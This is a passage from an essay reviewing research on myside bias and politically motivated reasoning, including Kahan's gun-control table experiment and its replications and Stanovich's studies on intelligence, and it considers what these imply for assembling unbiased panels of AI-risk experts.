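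"High literacy" here means high for the general public. Only 12% of the sample solved a well-known problem about the price of a bat and a ball, and only 3% correctly worked out the chance that a woman with a positive mammogram has a tumour. In that example, 9 of every 18 women who test positive have a tumour, so the answer is 50%. An AI researcher would probably score far above most of these respondents, and the trend found among them may not continue at higher scores.

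### Identity or prior beliefs

Kahan and colleagues use two imaginary people to illustrate how dissenting from a group can harm someone socially. An oil refinery worker in Oklahoma City may be shunned by his coworkers if he worries about climate change, and so may an English professor in Boston if she calls the scientific consensus a hoax. The researchers present identity protection as their best provisional explanation of the results and say that it needs experimental tests.

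A survey cannot provide those tests. The refinery worker would give the same low rating whether he feared his colleagues' disapproval or believed what he had heard, so a correlation between group values and perceived risk does not distinguish the effect of identity from that of prior beliefs.

The direction of causation is also uncertain. Half of the worldview statements concern how far government should interfere in people's lives. Someone who comes to believe that the climate is in danger may therefore decide that government should limit what individuals do, which would lower her score on the individualism scale.

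### Choosing whom to call an expert

People can start to disagree before they look at any evidence, when they decide which experts to trust. In a companion experiment to these surveys, Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman (2011) found that members of the public more readily called a credentialed scientist an expert when his conclusion fit their worldview.

An organiser who fills an AI risk panel with people who strike her as knowledgeable and sensible may end up with people whose conclusions she already finds plausible, even if she never meant to stack the panel. Asking each recruit to suggest others would probably make the imbalance worse, because researchers tend to know and respect members of their own camp. The panel comes out lopsided whether the choices reflect loyalty or honest prior beliefs.

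When the camps on a panel are far apart, a lopsided mix can greatly change the result. Suppose six of ten panellists put the probability of some disaster at 10% and four put it at 0.1%. If the organiser replaces two of the six with members of the other camp, the median estimate falls from 10% to 0.1% without anyone changing their mind.

Organisers can reduce the problem by writing down what qualifies someone before they consider names, though the best-known figures in AI have usually made their conclusions public. They could also let each camp nominate its own members and report each camp's estimates separately. Kahan and colleagues similarly advise using culturally diverse communicators to explain science to the public, because people give more credit to those they feel an affinity with. A panel that includes respected members of every camp may be easier for each camp to accept. However,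 the experiment tested laypeople, and AI researchers who know a colleague's work in detail may judge it more on its merits.

### Topics and countries where the pattern weakens

Climate change may be an unusual subject. In *Science beliefs, political ideology, and cognitive sophistication*, Pennycook and two co-authors gave two samples of 691 and 1,018 Americans 17 statements on scientific and pseudoscientific subjects. Conservatives might be expected to reject the science on some of these, such as evolution, and liberals on others. People in a pilot test thought that every topic divided the parties, but Republicans and Democrats gave very similar answers to most of the statements. Climate change showed the strongest political division, and basic science knowledge predicted people's beliefs more consistently than politics did.

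This result shows that a topic can be less tribal than its reputation suggests, and the same could be true of AI risk. It does not refute Kahan, who expects identity-protective reasoning only where a position has become a sign of group membership. In two experiments, the researchers also asked people to evaluate arguments about climate change in a partisan way. Better reasoners did not become more polarised, and if anything were less so, which is harder to reconcile with the amplification claim. But people who take a partisan line on request may reason differently from people who fear what their friends will think.

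Fischer, Huff and Said (2022) likewise found no sign that science literacy drives motivated reasoning about climate change. Their result and the small 2012 effect suggest that if literacy does widen the gap over climate change, the effect is small enough for some studies to miss.

The pattern also varies by country. The comparison of beliefs about the pandemic in Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States found the widest political divisions in the United States. Most surveys in this field are American, so they come from a country where one would expect the pattern to be strong. AI researchers work in many countries, and American categories of party and worldview may not help much to predict which camp a researcher in London or Beijing belongs to.

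### Cognitive ability and COVID-19

The COVID-19 pandemic let researchers study how opinion forms on a new danger. *Study finds coronavirus-related polarization is stronger among people higher in cognitive ability* (Dolan, 2021) reports that Brittany Shoots-Reinhard and colleagues surveyed 1,267 Americans in five waves between February and July 2020. Liberals reported more distress than conservatives and saw a greater threat to their finances and to supplies of food and medicine. Conservatives were less willing to buy products from Wuhan, where the outbreak began. These differences were larger among people with high verbal ability, but numerical ability had no such effect.

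The same pattern appeared in a separate panel of 4,494 people, where verbal ability also went with wider divisions over state health insurance and a ban on certain rifles. The 2012 survey by Kahan and colleagues tested numeracy and science knowledge but not verbal skill. People who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others, so some of the polarisation found among numerate people may have been associated with verbal ability instead.

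Shoots-Reinhard and her colleagues attribute part of the effect to what people read and watched. Verbally able liberals turned more to liberal outlets such as the *New York Times*, and verbally able conservatives to conservative ones such as Fox News. People also interpreted the same facts differently, with conservatives, for example, more likely to think that if cases were rare they would stay rare. Both patterns could come from loyalty or from honest trust in different outlets.

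AI experts have strong verbal ability, and events have not yet shown who is right about AI risk, as was the case with COVID-19 in early 2020. The survey gives some reason to look at which sources the members of each camp read, as well as how well they reason.

### German attitudes to AI

Hemesath and Tepe (2025), in *Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy*, studied how members of the public read evidence about AI. In two survey experiments with 1,692 and 2,464 German adults, participants saw a small table from an invented evaluation study and had to say which of two procedures did better.

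In one version, clerks who processed parking permit applications left 348 people satisfied and 98 dissatisfied, while an AI system left 202 satisfied and 41 dissatisfied. The clerks satisfied more people, but the AI system satisfied a higher proportion, 83% against 78%. Other participants saw the numbers swapped, so that the clerks did better. A control group saw the same figures labeled "Municipality A" and "Municipality B". The larger experiment used similar tables on the safety of self-driving cars and on forecasts of whether prisoners would reoffend.

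Participants had already answered a questionnaire about their attitudes to AI. In the control group, these attitudes did not affect who read the parking-permit table correctly. When the table compared clerks with AI, people whose attitudes strongly favoured the correct answer were about 20 percentage points more likely to choose it than the control group, and people whose attitudes strongly opposed it were more than 20 points less likely. The results for self-driving cars were similar. For forecasts of reoffending, attitudes mattered only when the correct answer was unwelcome.

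This design avoids some of the problems with surveys. Hemesath and Tepe assigned the tables at random, and each table has a correct answer that doesn't depend on the reader's prior beliefs. Someone who distrusts AI can reasonably doubt that such a study is sound, but should still be able to say which procedure did better in it.

However, participants got the parking-permit table right only 52% of the time, and guessing would have produced 50%. Many probably could not work out the answer and chose the one that fitted their existing views. Hemesath and Tepe controlled for education but did not test numeracy, so the experiments don't show whether the bias grows or shrinks with skill.

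The results also do not show identity-protective cognition. The questionnaire asked about hopes, worries and feelings concerning AI, and a person can find AI sinister without belonging to any group that thinks so. The results are better described as myside bias. People's views on whether the state should regulate AI more strictly, which are closer to politics, had a weaker and less consistent effect. But the researchers had to measure these views with a single question, because answers to the set of questions they had planned to use were not consistent enough with one another.

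Hemesath and Tepe also cite earlier work in which people's political position explained little about how they wanted the state to regulate AI. They suggest that politicians had not yet argued about AI enough for their supporters to know which position to take, and that this may change as laws such as the European Union's AI Act make the subject more prominent. The theory of cultural worldviews would predict a sharper division, since large companies build AI. If views on AI do become a marker of political identity, earlier surveys will be a poor guide to public opinion after that change.

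An AI researcher can compare 78% with 83%, so she would seldom make this particular mistake. She is also much more likely than the German parking-permit applicants to have colleagues who care which answer she gives.

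## Laboratory studies of myside bias and intelligence

Surveys can show that people who know more science still disagree. Laboratory experiments come closer than surveys do to measuring how fairly each person treats evidence, because they compare how people handle material that supports their opinion with how they handle material that opposes it. Much of this work comes from the psychologist Keith Stanovich of the University of Toronto and his colleagues Richard West and Maggie Toplak. They found that intelligence made almost no difference to myside bias in their experiments. They had expected more intelligent people to show less of it, since intelligent people tend to avoid most of the other reasoning errors that psychologists test for.

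### Listing arguments

One method is to ask people for their thoughts on a controversial question and count the arguments on each side. Perkins (2019), in *Learning to reason*, chose questions that were current when he ran his experiments, such as a freeze on nuclear weapons, and on which anyone could find plenty to say for both sides. In one experiment, 20 high-school students gave an average of 3.5 arguments for their own side and 0.7 for the other.

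Perkins also compared such counts with scores on a short intelligence test. Among 99 college and postgraduate students, those with higher scores gave more arguments for their own side (a correlation of .37, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one) but no more for the other side (−.08). He concluded that the higher-scoring students were somewhat more biased. Among 36 high-school students, however, test scores had no significant relation to either count, and Perkins could not explain the difference.

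Toplak and Stanovich (2003), in *Associations between myside bias on an informal reasoning task*, asked 112 undergraduates for arguments for and against their position on three issues. The students heavily favoured their own side, but the size of the bias did not correlate with their cognitive ability. Time at university may have mattered more, since students who had been there longer showed less bias, according to The Wright Initiative's *Myside bias example*. But Stanovich later wrote in the Quillette essay *The Bias that Divides Us* (2020) that myside bias does not correlate with educational level.

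Learning to argue does not necessarily reduce myside bias either. Perkins tested 41 students before and after their first year at a prestigious law school. At the start, they gave an average of 4.1 arguments for their own side and 0.9 for the other, and the balance had barely changed by the end of the year. After two semesters, students in a high-school debate class gave one more argument for their own side and no more for the other.

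People can usually think of more opposing arguments than they list. When an interviewer pressed the 20 high-school students for further reasons without suggesting any, they added so many for the other side that their lists became nearly balanced. But only three changed their minds, and students with higher test scores tended to change less in their confidence in their position. Someone who lists a balanced set of arguments may still weigh them unevenly, so researchers also need to measure how people judge the arguments they are given.

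### Judging evidence and facts

In a series of experiments, Klaczynski and colleagues showed people descriptions of flawed, invented studies whose results agreed or disagreed with their opinions. People were harsher on the studies that contradicted their opinions. Those with greater verbal ability wrote better critiques of both kinds of study, but the difference in harshness was no smaller for them. Stanovich and West found much the same when students graded arguments about abortion that experts had judged to be about equally strong.

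Suppose that people of average intelligence find two flaws in a study they agree with and four in one they disagree with, while more intelligent people find four and six. The more intelligent people do better on both studies, but both groups find two more flaws in the study they disagree with. That difference would be smaller for the more intelligent group if intelligence reduced the bias, and larger if intelligence increased it.

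Asking people to grade a study may remind them to be fair. Stanovich and West (2007), in *Natural myside bias is independent of cognitive ability*, tried to avoid such reminders. They grouped students by sex, smoking, drinking and strength of religious belief, asked them to rate a contentious factual claim connected with each, and measured bias as the difference between the groups' average ratings. Smokers, for example, were less willing than non-smokers to accept that second-hand smoke is harmful. This design gave students little reason to suspect that the study was about bias. In two experiments with 1,484 university students and eight comparisons, the researchers found very little evidence that the differences were smaller among students with higher cognitive ability.

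A difference between how smokers and non-smokers judge the danger of smoking does not show which group is wrong, and some of it may come from what they have read or experienced. It also need not involve a group's standing, since a smoker may play down the danger for her own comfort. The method is therefore only a rough measure of myside bias, and it does not isolate identity-protective cognition.

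*On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability* (Stanovich and West, 2008) reports another experiment, in which national loyalty may have played a part. One group of American students read that a German car was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill people in the other vehicle in a crash, and that the United States was considering banning it. Another group read the same about an American car, the Ford Explorer, which Germany was considering banning. About 78% of the first group wanted the United States to ban the German car, but only 51% of the second group wanted Germany to ban the Explorer. Students in the upper half of the sample on intelligence were as biased as those in the lower half.

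This design comes close to the test Kahan recommends, because the evidence of danger stayed the same while the nationality of the car changed. But the country deciding on the ban changed too, so some students' answers may have reflected reluctance to tell Germans what to allow on German roads rather than bias in weighing evidence.

### Reducing and increasing the bias

*Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence*, a review of these experiments, concludes that the size of the bias has very little relation to intelligence. That is as much evidence against intelligence increasing myside bias as against intelligence reducing it. The claim that intelligence increases the bias therefore needs separate evidence, and the best-known support comes from the gun-control experiment.

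Perkins's college students are the main exception, but his result can be interpreted another way. People who are good at finding arguments will find more for the position they hold, and they may hold it because they know good arguments for it. Counting their arguments does not show whether they would give too little weight to a good argument against it. The organiser of an expert panel should therefore not expect less myside bias from recruiting the cleverest people available, but these experiments give little reason to expect more.

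Intelligence does help when people know that they must set their opinions aside. In one reasoning task, researchers tell people to ignore what they know about smoking and to assume that all things that are smoked are good for the health and that cigarettes are smoked. They then ask whether it follows that cigarettes are good for the health. It does, though the conclusion is false, and more intelligent people are better at seeing this. Participants in the experiments on abortion and cars were given no similar instruction, and Stanovich and his colleagues suggest that intelligent people are no more likely than others to realise without one that they should set their opinions aside.

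If so, how much an expert's intelligence helps may depend on how the question is asked. Like the smoking task, a question about a conditional probability requires the expert to put a belief aside, whereas a question about how dangerous AI is overall does not.

This explanation also makes myside bias look less unusual than Stanovich says it is. In his Quillette essay he calls it an outlier because intelligent people are less prone to almost every other bias. His examples include neglecting base rates (ignoring how common something is) and the conjunction fallacy (rating two events together as more probable than either one alone). But in 2008 Stanovich and West reported seven studies in which many biases, including these two, were uncorrelated with cognitive ability. The link between intelligence and bias may depend as much on whether the task signals that people should distrust their first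 reaction as on which bias it measures.

*Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence* (Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues, 2021) reports a strong link between intelligence and rational thinking in general, with an estimated correlation of .54 among 331 people with a wide range of ability. The estimate is for the underlying abilities, each measured with several tests, which removes much of the random error in single tests. The rationality tests covered base rates, the conjunction fallacy and a puzzle about how to check a rule, and did not ask people to judge evidence on issues they cared about. Burgoyne and colleagues mention myside bias as an exception to the usual pattern. An organiser could reasonably expect intelligent experts to make fewer mistakes with probabilities, even if their opinions affected how they read the evidence as much as anyone else's.

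### The bias blind spot

Emily Pronin and colleagues found that people think biases are much more common in others than in themselves, a tendency psychologists call the bias blind spot. West, Meserve and Stanovich (2012) examined whether more able people have a smaller blind spot, using measures such as college entrance test scores and the Cognitive Reflection Test. People who scored higher had, if anything, a larger blind spot.

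Intelligent people may be right to think themselves less biased than average, because they are less prone to many biases. Stanovich argues that they go wrong when they assume the same about myside bias, where their ability gives them no advantage. Someone who knows she rarely falls for trick questions may therefore trust her political judgement too much.

*The New Yorker* covered the study in an article titled "Why smart people are stupid". A commenter on the online forum LessWrong objected, in the discussion *The New Yorker article on cognitive biases*, that the magazine had turned a finding about the blind spot into a claim that smart people are more susceptible to biases. The paper states twice that most biases are less common among people of higher ability.

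Stanovich thinks the blind spot is likely to be worst in people who are intelligent, highly educated and strongly committed to an ideology, because they assume they reasoned their way to their opinions. His example is university social scientists, most of whom are liberal. He cites a meta-analysis (a statistical combination of earlier studies) by Peter Ditto and colleagues to show that liberals are also prone to myside bias. It covered 41 experiments with over 12,000 participants and found about the same degree of partisan bias in liberals and conservatives. But it did not compare professors with other people, so his claim about academics is only a plausible extension of its findings.

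Many AI researchers are also intelligent and highly educated, and some are strongly committed to a position on AI risk. If Stanovich is right, an organiser would learn little by asking them whether they are biased, because an expert could sincerely agree that both camps are prone to bias while thinking mainly of the other camp.

### Biased people or biased beliefs

*The Elusive Search for Individual Differences in Myside Thinking* (2022) reports that people who show a strong myside bias on one issue do not necessarily show it on another, unrelated one. Stanovich concludes that the bias depends more on the belief than on the person who holds it, and he doubts that some people are generally more biased than others. If he is right, an organiser could not rely on a test on one controversial subject to decide whom to leave off a panel on an unrelated one.

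Stanovich distinguishes testable beliefs, which people hold because of evidence, from convictions, which they hold with emotional commitment and often because of their values. His example is a psychology professor who knows the evidence that intelligence is substantially heritable but wishes it were not. She reasons properly if she uses what she knows to judge whether a new study is credible. If she instead judges the study as though heritability were zero because she wants it to be, she shows the kind of myside bias he considers irrational.

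This account explains little if researchers infer a conviction only from its holder's bias, so they need to measure the strength of the belief separately. *Informal reasoning with and without the Internet*, a Georgia Tech thesis, did so in experiments in which people listed arguments. It reports that the strength of people's prior opinions and their exposure to the issue best predicted how well they reasoned, while no personal trait was a robust predictor.

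Perkins also found that the same people could be even-handed on one question and one-sided on another. He recruited 39 adults who were making a major personal decision, such as one about a job or a marriage. On average, they gave 4.7 arguments for the option they favoured and 4.0 against it. On the nuclear freeze, they gave 2.5 arguments for their own side and 1.4 for the other. But Perkins had deliberately chosen people who were finding their decision hard, so their balanced lists may show only that undecided people see both sides.

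### The German signal-detection study

In *Ideologically biased evaluation of evidence*, Stolp, Finn and colleagues (2026) provide a newer test of whether bias carries over between topics. They asked two samples of German adults, 446 and 1,359 people, to mark short factual statements as true or false. The final version had twenty statements, ten about climate and energy and ten about migration and security. The correct answer suited the left for half of the statements and the right for the other half. For example, one true statement that suits the right is that building an electric car takes more energy than building one with a combustion engine.

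The researchers separated accuracy from bias with signal detection theory, a method for measuring how well people tell a signal from noise. They calculated two scores for each person. The accuracy score, d′, compares how often the person accepts true statements and false ones:

**d′ = z(share of true statements accepted) − z(share of false statements accepted)**

The bias score, b′, compares how often the person is correct when the right answer suits each side:

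**b′ = z(share correct where the answer suits the right) − z(share correct where it suits the left)**

The function z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 70% becomes 0.52 and 90% becomes 1.28. Suppose ten of the statements are true and ten are false, and Anna and Bernd each accept seven of the true ones and three of the false ones. They are equally accurate overall, and both have a d′ of 1.05. Anna is correct on seven of the ten statements whose correct answers suit the right and seven of the ten whose correct answers suit the left, so her b′ is 0. Bernd is correct on nine that suit the right and five that suit the left, so his mistakes mostly favor the right and his b′ is 1.28.

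In the larger sample, people whose mistakes leaned right on climate tended to make mistakes that leaned right on migration too, with a correlation of .35. Stolp and colleagues take this as evidence that bias is not purely tied to single issues. But people who are consistently left-wing or right-wing would produce this pattern even if the strength of their bias varied widely between issues. When the researchers compared only the size of each person's bias, ignoring its direction, the correlation between the topics was just .10. This is close to what Stanovich would predict, although each topic had only ten statements, and scores based on so few answers vary a lot by chance, which hides real consistency.

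The size of a person's bias also correlated only weakly with scores on a test of political knowledge (.15), education (.01) and accuracy (−.09). The researchers did not test intelligence, so these figures support Stanovich's independence result only indirectly. The accuracy score was unreliable. When the researchers split the test in two, one half predicted the other poorly, giving an estimated reliability of .23 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with .65 for the bias score. If the size of the bias is as reliable as the bias score, a true correlation of −.25 with accuracy would appear as about −.10. More accurate people could therefore be somewhat less biased than the observed correlation suggests.

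A person could get a high bias score by resisting unwelcome facts or just by getting their news from a right-leaning paper. Stolp and colleagues accept that their design cannot identify the cause. They also favoured statements where political orientation predicted who answered correctly, so the test would exaggerate how often politics affects factual knowledge in general.

The study also compared party loyalty with political values, which are easier to tell apart in Germany than in the two-party United States. Among 1,005 people, party identification accounted for about 28% of the variation in bias scores after controlling for age and sex. But when the researchers entered values first, values accounted for about 44%, and party identification added only 2 percentage points. This seems to favour values over group identity as an explanation. However, the values questions covered worries about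 climate change and about more foreigners coming to Germany, topics close to those of the test. They may have measured people's existing opinions on those topics, which could have come from a party or from friends.

If the bias does depend mainly on the belief, an AI expert might judge evidence about malware fairly but not evidence about human extinction. Good results on an unrelated exercise would then be a poor guide to how fairly she judges AI risk.

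### Students and experts

Most of the experiments on intelligence used university students, whose abilities vary less than the general public's, and a narrower range weakens correlations. If intelligence varies only two-thirds as much among students as in the whole population, the standard correction turns a correlation of −.10 between intelligence and bias among students into about −.15 in the population, while a correlation of zero stays at zero. The experiments could therefore have missed a modest benefit of intelligence, but they are unlikely to have missed a large one unless it appears only among people of lower ability than the students.

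The students' narrow range of ability is partly an advantage when applying these studies to AI risk, since AI researchers probably also vary less in ability than the public. The researchers differ more from the students in how much they know about the question. The 20 high-school students in Perkins's experiment had spent an average of half an hour thinking about their issue beforehand, whereas an AI researcher may have thought about AI risk for ten years. She has probably met the main arguments on both sides, which could make the opposing ones easier to recall. But those years could also have turned a testable belief into a conviction, especially if she has defended it in public.

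## The gun-control table experiment and its replications

Laboratory experiments on intelligence give the amplification claim little support. In a 2017 summary, Kahan names three studies as the main support for the claim, beginning with the 2012 survey on climate change. Kahan (2013), in which people rated the Cognitive Reflection Test, also seemed to support it. According to Stagnaro and colleagues, the evidence that researchers often describe as the strongest comes from an experiment in which people had to read a small table of numbers about guns.

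### The task

Some participants read about a new cream for skin rashes. Medical researchers had given it to one group of patients and not to another, and two weeks later counted how many in each group had got better or worse. Participants saw the four counts below, without the percentages.

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Share who got better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 74.8% |
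| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 | 83.6% |

Participants had to decide whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better or worse than people who did not.

Of the 298 patients who used the cream, 223 got better, and of the 128 who did not, 107 got better. The patients who used the cream did worse, but to see this one has to work out the proportion who recovered in each group. Most people take one of two shortcuts. Some compare the 223 cream users who got better with the 75 who did not, and forget that most patients recovered without the cream too. Others compare 223 with 107, a common error according to *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data*, and overlook that more than twice as many patients used the cream as went without it. Kahan and colleagues chose the numbers so that both shortcuts lead to the wrong answer.

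For some participants, the researchers swapped the column headings, so that 223 of the patients who used the cream got worse. Participants who relied on the shortcuts would then conclude that the cream does harm, but the correct answer is that it helps.

Other participants read that a city government was considering a ban on carrying concealed handguns in public. The numbers were the same, but the rows now showed cities with and without such a ban, and the columns showed how many had seen crime fall or rise in the following year. When 223 appeared under "decrease in crime", the table seemed at a glance to show that bans work, but cities with a ban were actually less likely to see crime fall. When 223 appeared under "increase in crime", the table seemed to show that bans backfire, but cities with a ban were actually less likely to see crime rise. Each participant saw only one of the four tables,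 chosen at random.

Participants only had to say which group did better in the table, and that question has a right answer, even though the figures are not strong evidence about creams or guns. The difference between 74.8% and 83.6% only just passes the usual test of statistical significance, and the imaginary researchers had not chosen at random which cities would have a ban. In a comment on *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, one reader worked through the numbers and objected that the arithmetic could not show whether the cream helped. The reader wanted to know, for example, whether the researchers had known which patients were using it.

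### What Kahan and colleagues found

Kahan and three colleagues, including the psychologist Ellen Peters, ran the experiment in the spring of 2013 with 1,111 American adults. They circulated a working paper that year and published the final version in 2017. They measured numeracy with nine word problems, of which the average participant solved 3.7, and placed participants on a single political scale that combined party and ideology.

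Overall, 59% of participants chose the wrong answer, which is worse than guessing and suggests that many took a shortcut. Among people in the top half on numeracy, 48% read the skin-cream table correctly, and only the top tenth reached 75%. Liberals and conservatives did about equally well on that table. Accuracy in the top tenth fell to 57% on the gun-control tables.

The regression equation in Kahan and colleagues' working paper gives rough estimates of how often different people would answer the gun question correctly. Here, a "liberal" or "conservative" is a person one standard deviation left or right of the average on the political scale.

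| Correct answer | Participant | 3 numeracy questions right | 7 numeracy questions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities with a ban did better | Liberal | 40% | 72% |
| Cities with a ban did better | Conservative | 19% | 20% |
| Cities with a ban did worse | Conservative | 63% | 86% |
| Cities with a ban did worse | Liberal | 35% | 46% |

Numeracy helped people much more when the correct answer suited their politics than when it didn't. A numerate conservative who saw evidence in favour of a ban would read it correctly only one time in five, about as often as a conservative with little numeracy. Averaged over the two versions, people whose politics favoured the correct answer were more accurate than their opponents by about 25 percentage points at the lower level of numeracy and about 45 points at the higher level.

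The amplification claim is based on these figures, which are less secure than their fame suggests. Kahan and colleagues put the widening at 20 points with a margin of error of 16, so the true figure could be as low as 4. The regression term that tests for the widening has a z-score of 2.17, just above the usual threshold of 1.96. The researchers also chose the form of the equation after looking at plots of the data, which makes it easier to get a result near the threshold by chance. Only about a tenth of the sample, some 110 people, solved seven or more of the numeracy problems. About half of them would have seen a gun table, leaving around 14 for each combination of table and political side.

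The gap between the parties at a given level of numeracy is much better established than the finding that it widens as numeracy rises. But part of the gap could come from prior expectations about whether a ban works. A person of average politics and numeracy was 26 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the ban appeared to raise crime than when it appeared to lower it, which the researchers hadn't predicted. They suggest that many participants of all political outlooks expected a ban not to work. If so, the effect of that shared expectation on accuracy was about as large as the gap between the parties among people with low numeracy.

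### The dispute over replication

In *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, Ballarini and Sloman (2017) gave 76 Brown University undergraduates nine problems each, on subjects such as gun control, affirmative action and fertiliser. The problems used tables, histograms or scatterplots. Students were more accurate when the correct answer suited their politics. Among students given no extra help, the difference was 25 points for the more numerate half and 26 points for the less numerate half. Ballarini and Sloman reported in the abstract that they had failed to replicate the "motivated numeracy effect".

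Kahan objected by e-mail in August 2017. *Failure of failure to replicate* reproduces the exchange. He complained that Ballarini and Sloman's study had far fewer participants than his own and too little variety in their politics and numeracy, and that casual readers would believe the abstract. Ballarini agreed that they should have used a different word from "replication". Sloman at first agreed that they had not failed to replicate any specific study of Kahan's. He then defended the report as a failed conceptual replication, meaning a test of the same hypothesis by a somewhat different method, and pointed out that each student had answered several problems. Gelman sided with Kahan and thought the study might be too noisy to show much.

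A comment on the same blog post gives a textbook example of why the number of participants matters. Jones runs a study and finds a significant effect (p = 0.03). Smith repeats it with a third as many people, finds no significant effect (p = 0.25), and announces a failed replication. The two effects are almost exactly the same size, but Smith had too few people to distinguish the effect from chance.

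Ballarini and Sloman were in the same position as Smith. After dropping the scatterplots, one other problem and 21 students, they had 206 answers from 55 people, and they acknowledged that the sample might be too small. The original experiment showed a gun table to about 555 people and estimated the extra gap at 20 points, give or take 16. Even if all 206 answers had been independent and about politics, the margin of error would have been about 26 points, larger than the estimated gap.

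Mark Brandt, a psychologist who had helped write guidelines for replication, made a related point in a guest post on Kahan's website. Giving each student several problems makes it easier to compare types of problem, but it helps much less in comparing numerate students with less numerate ones, because that comparison depends on how many students of each kind took part.

The shortage of conservatives is a less serious problem than Kahan suggested. About 1% of the students called themselves conservative, so the study can't show how conservatives reason. But the correct answer varied at random, so a study with enough liberals could still have tested whether politics sways numerate liberals more than less numerate ones.

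Kahan and Peters argued in a 2017 reply that the lack of statistical power made it misleading to speak of a failed replication. They also reported a replication of their own with positive results. A positive result from the original team is some evidence, but it cannot replace one from researchers with no stake in the finding.

### Other attempts

According to Stagnaro and colleagues, by 2023 one independent team had replicated the finding, in Australia, while six had failed to and three had found mixed results. The studies differ too much for this tally to settle whether the finding holds. A study can test the amplification claim only if there is already a gap between the parties and the task gives numerate people an advantage.

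*COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (Maguire, Persson and colleagues, 2022) reports a preregistered version of the experiment in which 1,500 Americans read tables about symptoms, masks, lockdowns, vaccines and hydroxychloroquine. Among the 1,114 people compared by party, Democrats and Republicans did about equally well on every table. On some topics, however, people of both parties did much better on one version of the table than on the version with the opposite answer, much as the original participants had done with the gun ban. Shared expectations probably explain this too. The study is good evidence that the politics of a topic do not always distort how people read figures about it. Because it found no distortion, it provides little evidence about whether distortion grows with numeracy.

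Lind and colleagues did find a gap when they asked 1,015 people about the effects of taking in refugees. *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases* (Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues, 2025) reports that accuracy was 69.3% among those whose beliefs fitted the correct answer and 50.5% among those whose beliefs did not. The gap was no wider among the more numerate. Lind's study is harder to dismiss than the one at Brown because its sample was nearly as large as Kahan's.

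Baker and colleagues also found that politics affected accuracy and that numeracy did not increase the effect. People did better on easier tables, but the effect of politics was only slightly smaller on them. Gustafsson and colleagues show one of the hard tables, with 25 and 7 in one row and 32 and 18 in the other. The proportions are 78% and 64%, so the first row has the better result, and anyone who only noticed that 25 is more than 7 would have reached the same answer. In Kahan's table that shortcut gives the wrong answer. Kahan argues that numerate people do the arithmetic when the shortcut gives an answer they dislike, so a table on which the shortcut works is a poor test of his explanation. It is still a fair test of the broader idea that numerate people are better at finding reasons to reject unwelcome evidence, and the result counts against that idea.

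Researchers disagree about how to classify the study that should have been the clearest, *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (Persson and colleagues, 2021). Stagnaro and colleagues count it among the mixed results, while Glüer-Pagin and Spectre list it among the studies that did not find the effect.

In the most recent experiment with the table, Gustafsson and colleagues tested 974 British adults, none of them Muslim. The political version asked whether allowing Muslim prayer rooms in German towns had increased or decreased support for Islamic extremism. Participants again did better when the correct answer fitted their ideology, which the researchers measured with a scale of right-wing authoritarianism. The researchers used numeracy only as a control variable, so the experiment adds to the evidence that politics affects accuracy but doesn't test the amplification claim. Connor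 and colleagues had found a similar political effect in western Europe.

### The representative replication

Kahan and his co-authors had argued that a test of the claim needs a large sample that represents ordinary Americans. To meet that requirement, Stagnaro and colleagues chose AmeriSpeak, a panel recruited by random sampling rather than from volunteers. Before they collected any data, a member of the original research team confirmed that the panel was representative enough. They registered their plan in advance and ran the experiment in January 2022 with 2,355 people, about twice as many as in 2013.

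Each participant received one of five subjects that pretests had shown to be highly polarising: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or higher taxes. Participants gave their position on the subject, answered nine numeracy questions and then read a table with Kahan's original numbers, which compared places that had adopted a policy with places that had not. They had to say whether the policy had increased or decreased an outcome such as gun deaths.

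People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the right answer suited their political identity. Controlling for their prior beliefs about the subject reduced the difference to 8.1 points, and a match with those beliefs added another 6.1 points. This is fairly strong evidence that political identity affects how people read a table, though the measure of prior beliefs may have missed some of their beliefs. Asking for people's positions first may also have inflated the effect, and Kahan sees the same weakness in the 1979 death-penalty experiment.

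The results for numeracy were quite different from the original ones. Accuracy rose by 11.1 points with each step up the numeracy scale when the correct answer suited participants' politics, and by 11.0 points when it did not. (The size of the figures suggests that a step is one standard deviation.) Under the amplification claim, the second number should have been close to zero. The estimated difference was 0.2 points (p = 0.94). The researchers also did not find the predicted pattern when they analyzed liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans separately.

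Some of the confidence intervals in the paper can't be right. The interval for the overall effect of numeracy runs from 0.035 to 0.077, but the estimate is 0.111. The intervals for the effect of numeracy when the answer was welcome and when it was unwelcome both run from about 0.10 to more than 0.30, around estimates of 0.11. For the difference that tests the amplification claim, the paper gives an estimate of 0.002 and an interval from −0.04 to 0.0043. An interval from this kind of regression should have its estimate in the middle, so the upper limit is probably 0.043 with a stray zero, a misprint that makes the result look more precise than it is. The estimates are consistent with one another and with their p-values, so copying errors are more likely than a faulty analysis.

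With the corrected limit, the experiment rules out the gap widening by more than about 4 points per standard deviation of numeracy. The original gap grew by 20 points over four numeracy questions, or about 10 points per standard deviation, so Stagnaro and colleagues can reject an effect of that size. A proportionally smaller effect is harder to exclude. The original gap was about 28 points at average numeracy and grew by more than a third of that per standard deviation. At the same rate, a 9.3-point gap would widen by about 3.4 points, which is just inside the interval. But an effect that small would have little practical importance, and nothing in the data suggests it exists.

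It is also unclear how much of the drop from about 28 points to 9.3 is real. Kahan's figure compares people with clear political leanings, while Stagnaro and colleagues average over everyone, including people with weak loyalties. Four of their five topics were also new.

The comparison on gun control alone is closer to the original experiment, but its result went in the opposite direction. People in the lower half on numeracy were 19.2 points more accurate when the answer suited them, while the difference in the upper half was 1.9 points and not significant. Numeracy seemed to protect people from bias on this subject. However, the reversal was not significant (p = 0.089), and only about a fifth of the sample read about guns, so it would be a mistake to replace one doubtful finding with its opposite. Only taxation showed a pattern like the original one, and that was not significant either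 (p = 0.069). We might see two weak results in opposite directions if numeracy had no consistent effect on bias.

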